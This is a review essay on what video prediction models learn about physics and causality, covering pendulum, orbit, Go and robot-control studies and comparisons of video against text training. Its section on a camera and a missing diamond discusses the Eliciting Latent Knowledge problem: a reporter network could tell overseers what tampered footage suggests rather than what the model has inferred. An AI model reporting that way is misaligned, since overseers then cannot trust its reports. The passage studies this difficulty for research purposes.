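When a clip started from a single frame with the lamp at 60 degrees, Hunyuan's lamp stayed still. When the clip instead started with two seconds of a true swing ending in the same position, the lamp swung at once, with the right change of period. Helios also left the lamp motionless in all 40 tests from 60 degrees. From 10 or 20 degrees, the lamp swung nearly every time in all six models.

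Li, Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a law from the state it applies to. To apply the law, a model needs the lamp's position and velocity, but a single frame doesn't show the velocity, so the model has to assume one. In the training videos, the lamp always began at rest, hanging roughly straight down. A lamp that starts at rest from 60 degrees was new to all the models, and only Wan usually handled it correctly.

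This explanation doesn't fully account for the frozen lamp. Whatever velocity the model assumes, a freely hanging lamp at 60 degrees can't stay there. The model may treat the picture as a lamp on a fixed arm, which would stay there. Or its rule for swinging may work only when the input includes movement. In the second case, the model has learned a narrower law than the real one, and the missing velocity is only part of the problem.

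### Beyond the nearest training clip

The adapted generators did more than imitate the nearest training case, unlike the models Kang and colleagues trained. The lamps in the training videos were between 0.81 and 1.51 metres long. The team tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres and calculated the length implied by each generated swing. Imitating the nearest training lamp would have given an error of 14 to 17 per cent, but Wan's typical error was at most 6.3 per cent.

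The models also took the length from the picture. They were given the length as a number too, but when the team supplied a wrong number, the lamp still swung at the speed that matched the length in the picture. In scenes with two or three objects, each object swung with its own period, although every training video showed just one. Wan could also animate a photograph of a real lamp with roughly the right timing.

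In another test, the team changed the earthquake after six seconds by halving the shaking, stopping it or switching to a different record. Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases, SANA in 27, and the other four models in between 53 and 63. No training video contained such a change, so a model couldn't do this by replaying familiar videos. The test counts as an intervention, but the team specified the ceiling's movement throughout, so the models didn't have to infer what caused the lamp to move.

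The generators' earlier training on large video collections probably explains much of the difference from Kang and colleagues' models, which were trained only on simulated balls. To check, Li, Wang and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on the lamp videos, reusing only Wan's encoder. On ordinary test cases, these models had about half the error of the adapted Wan, and they reproduced the longer period after two seconds of motion. But they lost the lamp's shape when a clip started from a single frame at a wide angle, and they merged three lamps into one. The lamp videos were therefore enough to teach the law, but the earlier training allowed the generators to apply it in unfamiliar scenes.

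It is unclear what in the earlier training made the difference. That training was not enough by itself, since the six generators couldn't produce a normal swing before they were trained on the lamp videos. The study therefore shows that these networks can learn a precise law from a few thousand clean clips of one kind of system, but not that they had already learned it from ordinary footage.

### Orbits without gravity

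In the lamp study, a law counts as learned if the generated motion obeys it, whatever form the law takes inside the network. Vafa and colleagues set a stricter standard in an experiment with planets, which is also closer to next-bit prediction. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. The model received the coordinates of the sun and planets at regular intervals, rather than images, and learned to predict the next token. Each token represented a coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values.

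The model predicted the orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly. The team then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

Next, they trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had software search for a short formula that matched its answers. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between the two bodies. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When a learner received the true masses, positions and velocities instead of the orbits, the same procedure recovered the correct law each time.

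The test is harder than it looks because the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its path. The model could therefore have learned exactly how gravity accelerates planets and still have to guess the force. This may explain some of the errors about mass, but it is a weaker explanation for formulas that leave out distance.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the tokens. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring positions are no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system, so the model has to learn which positions are close together. The model that Vafa and colleagues released had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues examined its codes, points on a circle came out as four blurred clouds. A model with such a poor map can't calculate distances accurately,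 let alone a force that depends on them.

In simpler experiments, doubling the number of possible positions required about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map. This would be less of a problem for a next-byte predictor because a byte has only 256 values. But a byte in a video gives the brightness of one pixel, so the model would still have to infer the planet's position.

Liu and colleagues then gave a transformer exact coordinates instead of tokens. At first, small errors built up until the planet crashed into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the predictions much more stable, and with the right amount of noise the model beat those that used tokens. But it hadn't quite found Newton's law. Linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the force less precisely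 (about 0.9). Much like Kepler, the model was apparently fitting an ellipse to the last 100 positions and continuing along it.

When the model could use only the last two positions, the result was reversed. The probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's position and velocity, but they do not show the whole curve. The model with the longer memory still predicted the orbits better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction alone would therefore favour the ellipse over the force.

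This only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. A model restricted to two positions can hardly continue the orbit without calculating the acceleration, so the researchers supplied part of Newton's approach themselves. All their planets also orbited a sun of the same mass. And they looked for the force with probes, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model could use it in a new task.

Geometry can substitute for mechanics unusually well in both studies' data, because undisturbed planets move in ellipses. A lamp in an earthquake follows no fixed curve, so a model has to track how it responds to each push. Video of things colliding, being pushed and breaking should similarly offer fewer shortcuts than video of undisturbed motion.

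### Law, state and rollout

A model that has learned the laws of physics can still generate a clip that breaks them, as the probes of Esmati and colleagues suggested. To generate a clip, the model has to estimate the state of the scene, apply a rule to it, and carry the result forward over many frames. An error in any of these steps can produce the same wrong picture.

The experiments with simulated balls are ambiguous in this way. Kang and colleagues interpret the slow ball that speeds up as a failure to learn inertia. But a model that misread the ball's speed as the nearest familiar one and kept it constant would produce nearly the same clip. The changes by Li, Liu and colleagues help with both problems, since their system calculates the speed from coordinates and then adds it up by a fixed rule. Removing either the coordinates or the rule made the gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions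 several times larger.

Much of the error in the lamp's motion came from small errors in position and timing that accumulated from one stretch of video to the next. When Li, Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own last two seconds with the true ones at each step, 61 to 76 per cent of the sideways error disappeared. Wan's lamp also lost energy up to twice as fast when the model generated fewer frames per step, so a swing could die out too early even though the model's rule for the period was correct. A next-bit predictor faces the same kind of problem because it also builds each prediction on its own earlier output.

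The six generators reproduced laws that act continuously, in every frame of a swing. Sudden events were harder to reproduce. The team trained one version of Wan on the lamp, a double pendulum and a block that rocks on a shaking floor. This version reproduced the double pendulum's two resonances and correctly made the block rock more slowly on wider swings. But a real block abruptly loses some speed each time it hits the floor, and the block in the generated clips lost at most 31 per cent as much as it should have.

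The encoder wasn't responsible, because clips that passed through only the encoder and decoder kept the full loss of speed. When the model was given the true preceding frames, the loss of speed it predicted was still less than half the right value, so accumulated errors weren't the main cause either. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that an impact is too brief to have much influence on training. The same would apply to a cup hitting the floor, as its fall fills several frames and the impact perhaps one. The problem can be overcome, since Kang and colleagues' models reproduced collisions almost perfectly within their training range, but those models had trained on up to three million clips that showed only two colliding balls.

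## Watching compared with acting

Collisions may be hard for a video model to learn, but they reveal something that falling objects can't. In a vacuum, a hammer and a feather fall side by side, so footage of free fall is compatible with any mass. When two balls collide head-on, they push each other equally hard, and the lighter one changes its velocity more:

m₁ / m₂ = −Δv₂ / Δv₁

Suppose one ball rolls at 3 metres per second into a second ball at rest, and afterwards they move in the same direction at 1 and 4 metres per second. Their velocities change by −2 and +4, so the first ball is twice as heavy as the second. The units cancel, so a viewer who can only measure pixels per frame gets the same ratio, as long as both balls are equally far from the camera. But such collisions never give the masses in kilograms, because doubling both masses would not change the motion.

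A viewer can find the ratio without touching the balls, given footage of the right kind of event. Someone who can act can cause that event instead of waiting for it. A viewer can't learn some other facts by watching, however long the footage is.

### Seeing and doing

A barometer's needle drops before a storm because the air pressure has fallen, and low pressure also brings the storm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the needle is low on 20 per cent of days, and that storms follow on 70 per cent of those days and 10 per cent of the others. Storms then occur on 22 per cent of all days. If we see a low needle, the chance of a storm is 70 per cent. If we choose a day at random and push the needle down with a finger, the chance stays at 22 per cent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the difference with a "do", which marks a change that somebody makes:

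P(storm | needle low) = 0.70
P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.22

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes Pearl's three levels of questions. Seeing is about what usually goes together, doing is about the effects of actions, and imagining is about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

In a second world with the same percentages, the needle itself causes the storms. If nobody touches a barometer, recordings of needles and skies from the two worlds are statistically identical. The needle drops before the storm in both, so the order of events doesn't distinguish them. A next-bit predictor would get the same log loss with either explanation, and even the ideal predictor could give more weight to one only because its program is shorter.

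Pearl concludes from this that a system trained only to optimise some property of observed data stays at the level of seeing, whatever that property is (quoted in Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*).

### Other people's experiments

However, ordinary video also shows people intervening in the world as they push, drop, open and break things. A clip of a child bending a barometer's needle while the sky stays clear is evidence that needles don't cause storms. Lampinen and colleagues similarly argue that experimental results described in text are still evidence from interventions, even though the model only reads about them. They also cite earlier work in which a neural network inferred causes from data that included interventions but didn't label them.

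People usually have reasons for what they do. They take umbrellas out before it rains, for example, so a viewer who treated every human action as an experiment would wrongly conclude that umbrellas cause rain. To learn an action's effect, the viewer has to rule out that whatever prompted the action also caused the outcome, and footage often doesn't show what prompted it.

Inferring causes from video is easier in everyday mechanics, where causes mostly act through contact. If a cup starts to slide at the moment a hand reaches it, there are few other plausible causes. Air pressure is invisible and acts over a whole region, which is why the barometer is a good example for Pearl's side. Watching should teach a model more about objects that visibly push each other than about weather or magnetism.

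Text also contains experiments, often with an explanation of the result. Lampinen and colleagues tested what a passive learner could learn from records of experiments. They built small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. An expert program first changed each variable to see what happened, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A network learned to imitate recordings of this expert without trying anything itself. In all the recordings, D had no influence on E. When the network was then allowed to act in new worlds where E depended mainly on D, it performed the experiments, used the new link and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simple rules based on correlations.

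The network had learned a method for finding causes, but it still had to intervene in each new world to use it. In a harder version, the network saw pictures of objects and had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. It learned to do this much less readily unless it also had to predict explanations in words. In a related test, the rewarded object in the training data was always the odd one out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the pictures couldn't show which feature mattered. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

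Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples in which two of the three properties mattered. It could then handle a case in which the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results support the view that text has an advantage over wordless clips because a writer can state which of several differences mattered most. They are less encouraging for ordinary video, because the recordings listed every action of an expert who experimented systematically, and the worlds had few variables and no feedback loops.

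### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from the other end. They ask what an agent must have learned if it succeeds at a wide range of tasks. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current state completely;
- every state can lead to every other through some series of actions, and at least two actions exist;
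- the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and stays the same over time;
- for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

A world model here means an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The proof recovers it from the agent's choices alone. Suppose we want the probability that a push topples a block. We give the agent a goal that it can reach in either of two ways: the block falls at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or it falls more often than that. The agent has to commit to one of them with its first action, and a capable agent tends to choose the likelier one. Repeating this with other thresholds narrows down the probability. The error in the estimate is at most

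√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the last assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error.

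The theorem doesn't require the agent to have learned by acting, so its conclusion would also hold if video could teach the agent the same probabilities. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and the agent can remain ignorant of very rare events. It also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, which excludes any agent that relies on a camera. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) later covers that case.

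Still, the definition shows what a plain video predictor lacks. A predictor that receives no actions learns an average over whatever people tend to do:

P(next state | state) = Σ P(action | state) × P(next state | state, action), summed over the actions

If people in the clips nearly always lift a cup when they reach for it, the model can do well by predicting that the cup will rise. It may learn very little about what happens when somebody pushes the cup instead. To learn how each action affects the cup, it needs to identify the actions.

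### Actions inferred from unlabelled video

Internet video rarely comes with a record of actions, but a model can infer them from the changes they produce. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, did this with 30,000 hours of video of platform games, in which a character runs and jumps. Nothing in the data showed which buttons the players had pressed. The part of Genie that infers the actions learns as follows:

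- an encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame;
- it describes the difference by choosing one of eight codes, called latent actions;
- a decoder receives the frames so far and the code, but not the next frame, and tries to produce that frame;
- training adjusts both to reduce the decoder's error.

Eight codes carry only three bits, far too few to contain a picture. The encoder can reduce the error most by using them for large changes that the earlier frames don't determine. In a platform game, these changes usually come from the player's button presses. A much larger network then learns to predict the next frame from earlier frames and the latent action. It predicts the frame by filling in missing codes from a learned encoder, so this isn't next-bit prediction.

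Once Genie is trained, a person can play by choosing a code for each frame. The player doesn't know at first what each code does, but its effect stays the same from scene to scene, like a button on an unfamiliar controller. Bruce and colleagues also used Genie to label videos of an expert playing CoinRun with these codes, though Genie had almost certainly never seen the game, and trained a network to imitate the expert. With only 200 samples that included the real actions, this network did as well as one trained entirely on real actions.

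The part that infers actions reads raw pixels. When the team gave it codes from the learned encoder instead, the chosen actions had less influence on the generated video. They suspect the encoder had lost some information about movement.

A latent action labels a change but doesn't identify what caused it. In a street scene, the eight codes might describe passing buses or a shaking camera. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes two later models that extend the method. AdaWorld transfers latent actions from one environment to another, and the other model combines them into longer skills.

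Google DeepMind released the latest version, Genie 4, to selected testers on 27 October 2026. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) reports that users steer it with a keyboard and typed instructions. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans*, DeepMind says the model simulates collisions and aerodynamics accurately and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* adds that details can still drift. These are mostly the company's own claims. Genie 4 also relies on Google's Gemini models, which were trained on text, so its abilities are poor evidence of what unlabelled video can teach by itself.

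### Learning Go from pictures of the board

*VideoWorld* tests more directly whether a model can learn a skill by watching. It turned about ten million games of Go on a small 9-by-9 board into videos and trained a 300-million-parameter model to predict the next frame, one code at a time. The model received no rules or text. To play, it generated a picture of the next position, and a small separate network, trained on some labelled examples, converted the picture into a move.

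The model made legal moves 99.7 per cent of the time. In a tournament, it had an Elo rating of 2317, compared with 2253 for a version of the Go program KataGo tuned to the level of a human 5-dan player and 2700 for the 9-dan version. By the usual Elo formula, it would score about 59 per cent against the 5-dan version and 10 per cent against the 9-dan version. The developers call this 5-dan professional level, but the model played against programs, not professionals, and on a small board.

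Predicting frames alone was not enough to reach this level. A version of the same size that did only that also learned to play legally, but its rating was 1998, slightly below the 1-dan program. A move adds one stone and sometimes removes others. A list of moves can record this change in a few tokens, but in video it is spread over codes that describe the whole board. The developers therefore trained another network to compress the changes over the next several frames into a few extra codes, and had the main model predict these as well. In tests with a smaller model, this raised the share of best moves from 44 to 81 per cent. Predicting the extra codes without the next frame gave 79 per cent, so most of the gain came from the compact description of change.

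The quality of the games mattered just as much. Some came from KataGo playing itself, and in the human games the developers replaced the players' moves with KataGo's choices. Without this replacement, a model trained on the human games found the best move 35 per cent of the time instead of 76. The video therefore contained the results of a great deal of earlier computation, much as Levine argues that text contains the results of human thought. The experiment shows that a model can copy expertise from pictures, but not that it would discover good play by watching weak players.

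The developers also tested the method on simulated robot arms. A model that only predicted frames succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts at pushing blocks, 24 per cent with drawers and 19 per cent with lights. Adding the extra codes raised these rates to 56, 75 and 72 per cent. Another 30,000 recordings raised them to 73, 91 and 94 per cent, close to the rates of a model trained on the true actions. In these tasks the model also received a short written instruction, so it did not learn entirely without text.

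### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robots

V-JEPA 2, the feature predictor that did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, has also controlled real robots. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video with no action data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. This predictor estimates the next frame's latent from the current frame's latent, the arm's position and an action.

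To carry out a task, the system receives a picture of the desired result. It tries out many possible actions in the predictor, picks the one whose predicted latent is closest to the latent of the goal picture, moves the arm and starts again. The team tested it in two labs that the recordings did not include, with ten trials per task in each lab. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with those of Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot actions:

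| Task | V-JEPA 2, cup | V-JEPA 2, box | Octo, cup | Octo, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| Move while holding it | 75 | 75 | 15 | 70 |
| Pick it up and place it | 80 | 65 | 15 | 10 |

Both systems always succeeded at moving the empty gripper to a given place. V-JEPA 2 placed the box more often than it grasped it, which is odd because placing the box requires grasping it first. In the placing task, the team also supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, which may have helped, and with 20 trials the difference could easily be due to chance.

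Assran and colleagues describe several weaknesses. The system has to work out from the picture which way the arm will move, and often the base of the robot isn't visible, so the team tried different camera positions by hand until one worked. Errors accumulate over longer plans, which is why placing an object required the intermediate pictures. In one reaching test, the predictor favoured a movement of about 5 centimetres when the correct one was 10.

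The robot recordings amount to less than a hundredth of one per cent of the video. The result shows that a model can connect actions to features learned from passive video with very little robot data, well enough to handle objects in a new lab. It doesn't show how much the million hours of video contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same predictor on an encoder that hadn't been trained on the video. The comparisons with Octo and Cosmos can't settle the question. Octo learned from over a million robot recordings and works very differently. Cosmos trained on 20 million hours of video and then on robot data, but failed to place either object in any trial, so more video was not enough. However, Cosmos tried only a tenth as many candidate actions as V-JEPA 2, and still needed four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds.

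Assran and colleagues call the recordings unlabelled because they have no labels for the task or whether the robot succeeded. But the recordings include the arm's position in every frame, from which the team calculated the actions. People had steered the arm by remote control, so the model never acted during training. It learned the effects of actions by watching the recordings alongside a record of those actions.

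### The camera and the missing diamond

A model may infer something from video that people then have trouble extracting from the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a thought experiment in which a vault protects a diamond and a model predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. A good model will correctly predict footage that shows the diamond. It may have to represent the theft internally to do so, but nothing in the predicted footage reveals this.

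We could train a second network, a reporter, to determine from the predictor's activations whether the diamond is still in the vault. We would train it on cases where people know the answer. But the reporter could learn to output either what the predictor has inferred or what a person would believe after watching the footage. Both would give the right answer in every training case. They differ only when the footage fools people, and people can't supply the right answers for those cases. As with the barometer, more data of the same kind can't show which one the reporter has learned.

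A predictor trained without text also has no words for a theft, but it can still answer with pictures. *VideoWorld* turned its model's extra codes back into images of the board, which showed moves the model predicted several turns ahead. In the vault, a picture of what the camera will show doesn't help, because the thief has faked the camera footage.

Researchers can add words after a model has trained on video. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder, trained without text, to a language model, and the combined system scored 84 per cent on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. This works for events that people can check, but the theft isn't one of them. A model trained on text has the words from the start, but it may have learned to say what people would believe.

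Richens and colleagues instead suggest extracting the world model from an agent's choices, which requires no labelled answers. However, their method needs a complete list of states that the agent can see, and a hidden theft would not be on that list.

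## Models trained with video compared with models trained on text alone

The most direct way to find out what video adds to text is to train two copies of the same network, one with video and one without, and give both the same tests. Several teams have done parts of this comparison. None of their models predicts raw bits, and most learn from the features of an encoder trained on captioned pictures.

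### A controlled experiment

A full version of the experiment needs at least four runs, because adding video also makes the training longer. All four would use the same network and start from random weights, so that no run benefits from earlier training. With invented amounts of data, they might look like this:

| Run | Text | Added data |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 500 billion tokens | none |
| More text | 500 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens of new text |
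| Video | 500 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens of raw video |
| Shuffled video | 500 billion tokens | the same video with its frames in random order |

If the video run beats the text-only run, the gain could come from the video or from the longer training. The run with more text takes as much compute as the video run, so comparing those two shows which kind of data the model learns more from. Shuffled frames still show what objects look like, but mostly not how they move, so any advantage of ordinary video over shuffled video should come from motion. Each run would also be repeated with different starting weights to show how much the scores vary by chance.

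The video would have to be silent and free of subtitles and signs, or the model would get text through the video. To test next-bit prediction, the model would read raw pixel bytes, which would greatly limit the amount of footage. At one byte per token, 500 billion tokens amount to about eight weeks of greyscale video at 64 by 64 pixels and 25 frames a second.

Every model would then answer physical questions in words, including questions about situations that nobody has described in writing. Physical prediction is harder to compare because a text-only model can't watch a clip. Researchers could describe motion in numbers, such as a ball's height at successive moments, and ask for the next value. Or they could briefly train every model on the same clips and count how many each needs before it predicts well.

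Some questions about videos can be answered without watching them. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) gives 17 models the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks, but not the videos. Some of these models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were never trained on images or video. If such a model reliably answers a question, we can't use that question to measure what another model learned from watching video.

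### Training on text and video from scratch

Developers have long worried that different kinds of data compete for a network's capacity. In 2023 Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues added a term to the usual scaling laws to measure how much two kinds of data help or hinder each other. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University, including LeCun, examined how training on video affects a network's ability to model text. They trained networks from scratch on 520 billion text tokens, either alone or with 520 billion tokens of other data, such as uncaptioned video or captioned images.

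Their standard network uses about 1.5 billion parameters for each token. It learns text by next-token prediction and images by flow matching. A frozen encoder, SigLIP 2, turns each video frame into 256 tokens. The team used one frame per second, so 520 billion tokens correspond to about 64 years of footage, counting any repeats.

The effect on language was measured by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the log loss per token in bits. At a perplexity of 16, a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. On web text similar to the training data, the model trained on text and video had slightly lower perplexity than the one trained on text alone. On a less familiar collection of notes, every model trained on a mixture had higher perplexity than the text-only model.

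Among the mixtures, text with uncaptioned video had the lowest perplexity on both collections, and text with captioned images had the highest. Tong and colleagues attribute the harm to the captions, which differ from ordinary web text, rather than to the images. When they replaced web captions with artificial ones, which resemble web text even less, perplexity rose further.

These effects are small. In a separate comparison at 10²¹ FLOP, a model trained on both text and visual data had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, compared with 13.6 for a text-only model. In log loss, that is 3.73 bits per token against 3.77, a difference of less than 1 per cent. In a mixture-of-experts design, where each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks, the text-only model did better, with a perplexity of 12.0 compared with 12.3 for the combined model.

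The 520-billion-token comparison also doesn't hold compute constant. The mixed runs processed twice as many tokens as the text-only run and used roughly 9 × 10²¹ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²¹. These runs show that a network can learn from video with little harm to its language ability, but they don't show that video is a better use of the extra compute than more text.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of physical reasoning because it weighs all tokens equally, and few sentences on the web depend on how things fall or collide.

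The network's design may have limited how much training on video could improve text prediction. Text and images shared the attention layers but had separate feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token by itself. In one comparison, this separation lowered perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. Separate layers reduce competition between the two kinds of data, but they might also make it harder for the model to use what it learns about motion to predict text.

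### Raw pixels and learned codes

SigLIP 2 had already been trained on pictures paired with text, so the standard runs don't show what a network could learn from uncaptioned video alone. The encoder also discards detail. Tong and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct pictures from different layers of SigLIP 2. The squared error was about seven times as large from the last layer, which their model uses, as from the first. Accuracy at recognising what the pictures show rose from 12.8 per cent at the first layer to 86.3 per cent at the last.

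The team also trained networks without a learned encoder. They cut each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so each token held 588 colour values. Among the visual formats, raw pixels gave the lowest perplexity on text, though the differences were small. Networks trained on raw pixels generated worse images than those trained on encoder features, but they weren't far behind at answering questions about images. Tong and colleagues consider raw pixels promising, particularly with more compute. The team still trained these networks with flow matching, which doesn't predict pixels one at a time.

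The model Emu3 is closer to next-bit prediction in this respect. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (Hwang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a single transformer trained from scratch on text, images and video, all as tokens from a fixed list. The paper on its successor, Emu3.5, calls such models "world learners" in its title. But finding out what video contributes to such a model would require comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained without video.

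### Navigation and questions about images

Tong and colleagues found a clearer benefit from video in navigation. Their model receives four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and generates the view after the movement. To plan a route to a place shown in a picture, software has the model predict where each of 120 two-second sequences of eight movements leads. The software keeps the five sequences whose last predicted frame looks most like the goal picture and averages their movements. The score depends on how far the resulting path is from the robot's true path.

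The team trained one model on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and others on the same amount plus another 50 billion tokens of various kinds of data. Adding uncaptioned video helped the most, more than adding navigation data. Captioned images and plain text also helped. Unlike in the perplexity comparison, the models given extra data all had the same amount of training, so longer training can't explain video's advantage over more navigation data.

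In another series, each model was trained on 200 billion tokens, of which navigation data made up between 0.1 and 25 per cent. Performance levelled off at about 1 per cent navigation data, or 2 billion tokens. The team concludes that the models learned most of what they needed from general data. The model also followed commands unlike those in the navigation data, such as "get out of the shadow!", though the evidence for this is only a set of examples.

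To navigate, a model must know how a view changes when the camera moves, which involves distance, perspective and objects that hide one another. It needs to know very little about forces. The general training video would also have been a poor source of knowledge about forces, because at one frame per second it shows a falling cup in midair at most once.

Training on video also improved answers to questions about images. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of either video, captioned images or text did better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. Adding plain text also helped, so much of the benefit may come from variety. The score is an average over 16 benchmarks, some about charts, documents and diagrams, so it doesn't show how much the models learned about physical events.

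### The growing demand for visual data

Tong and colleagues also measured how a larger compute budget should be divided between model size and data. They used the IsoFLOP method, as Yan and colleagues did for next-pixel prediction, and fitted separate power laws for language and vision. With N for the best number of parameters, D for the best number of tokens and C for compute, the results for ordinary transformers were

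language: N ∝ C^0.47 and D ∝ C^0.53

vision: N ∝ C^0.37 and D ∝ C^0.63

For language, model and data should grow at nearly the same rate. For vision, most of the additional compute should go into more data. Eliminating C shows how much data a model of a given size needs:

language: D ∝ N^(0.53/0.47) = N^1.13

vision: D ∝ N^(0.63/0.37) = N^1.70

A hundredfold increase in model size therefore requires about 180 times as much text but 2,500 times as much visual data. The required ratio of visual tokens to text tokens grows as N^0.57, so it is 100^0.57 ≈ 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 1,000^0.57 ≈ 51 times as high at 1 trillion. These factors give only the change in the ratio, not the ratio itself.

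This creates a problem for a model that learns both. If developers choose the amount of training that suits text, a large model will get too little visual data, but giving it enough takes far more compute than text alone would justify.

A mixture of experts reduces the problem because it has many parameters but uses only a few of them for each token. In the team's experiments with this design, the exponents for data were 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. By the same calculation, demand for vision data relative to language data grows about 5 times by 100 billion active parameters and 10 times by 1 trillion. The subnetworks also specialised without being assigned a kind of data. Most specialised in text, while those for images or for both became more common in the later layers.

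The factors of 14 and 51 are very sensitive to the exponents. With a visual exponent of 0.60 instead of 0.63, the factor at 1 trillion parameters would be about 13. The team also measured the visual loss on still images, and video may behave differently because successive frames repeat so much. For next-pixel prediction of small images, Yan and colleagues found that the model should grow slightly faster than the data. The need for so much data therefore probably depends on the encoding and the prediction target, and is not a fixed property of pictures.

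### Physical questions in words

None of these results shows whether training on video helps a model answer text questions about the physical world. Hwang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran the closest test. They started with Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and continued its training on about seven million YouTube clips, without captions or any other text. They then trained this model and an unchanged copy of the original on the same captioned images and image questions, so that both could handle pictures.

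During the video training, an encoder turned each frame into a grid of features, and the model predicted them one after another. The loss for each prediction v̂ of a feature vector v was the cosine distance

1 − (v̂ · v) / (‖v̂‖ ‖v‖)

This measure is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. The model predicts in the same order as a language model, but its target is a learned feature rather than a bit or a pixel. The encoder was first trained on pictures with text.

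The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Without video training | With video training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about videos, average of 4 tests | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Questions about images, average of 10 tests | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| Text, average of 14 tests | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| PIQA, physical questions in text | 72.3 | 72.2 |

PIQA tests whether a model can pick which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work. Scores with and without video training differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the video training made no measurable difference. No known study from 2026 shows that video training improves physical reasoning in text.

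The higher average for text doesn't change this. Nearly all of the gain came from three tests of mathematics and multi-step reasoning, where the later training with images had greatly lowered both models' scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original Qwen3 scored 73.4 per cent, the copy trained without video 49.9 and the copy trained with video 54.8. The video-trained model was 5.5 points ahead on a set of reasoning problems, but Hwang and colleagues report that two runs of the image training from the same starting point had differed by 11.7 points on those problems.

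The gains on images and video are larger, but they may have little to do with motion. The largest gain on any image test was 8.2 points, on questions about charts. On TempCompass, which tests detailed understanding of how events unfold over time, the model gained only 1.5 points. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 30 per cent of the video training. Hwang and colleagues say that training on shuffled frames would be needed to tell whether the model learned from the order of events or merely adapted to visual tokens.

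The clips contained one frame every five seconds. In that time, a pendulum one metre long completes about two and a half swings, and a falling cup has already landed and broken. A model can learn from such clips which scenes tend to follow each other, but not how anything accelerates. The result on PIQA therefore mainly shows that this kind of video training didn't improve physical reasoning in text, and is weak evidence that video can't improve it at all.

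Hwang and colleagues also trained versions of the model to write captions for the frames instead of predicting features. Training on captions of the next frame gave almost the same results on images and video as predicting features, but the average for text fell to 47.4. Training on captions of the current frame gave no gain on images. In these tests, at least, the model could benefit from video without a description of it in words.

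### A video model and a language model on the same puzzles

*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues, 2025) compared two pretrained models, the 5-billion-parameter video diffusion model CogVideoX1.5 and the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B. The team froze both models and added small sets of trainable weights in corresponding places. They trained these weights on the same tasks and counted how many examples each model needed.

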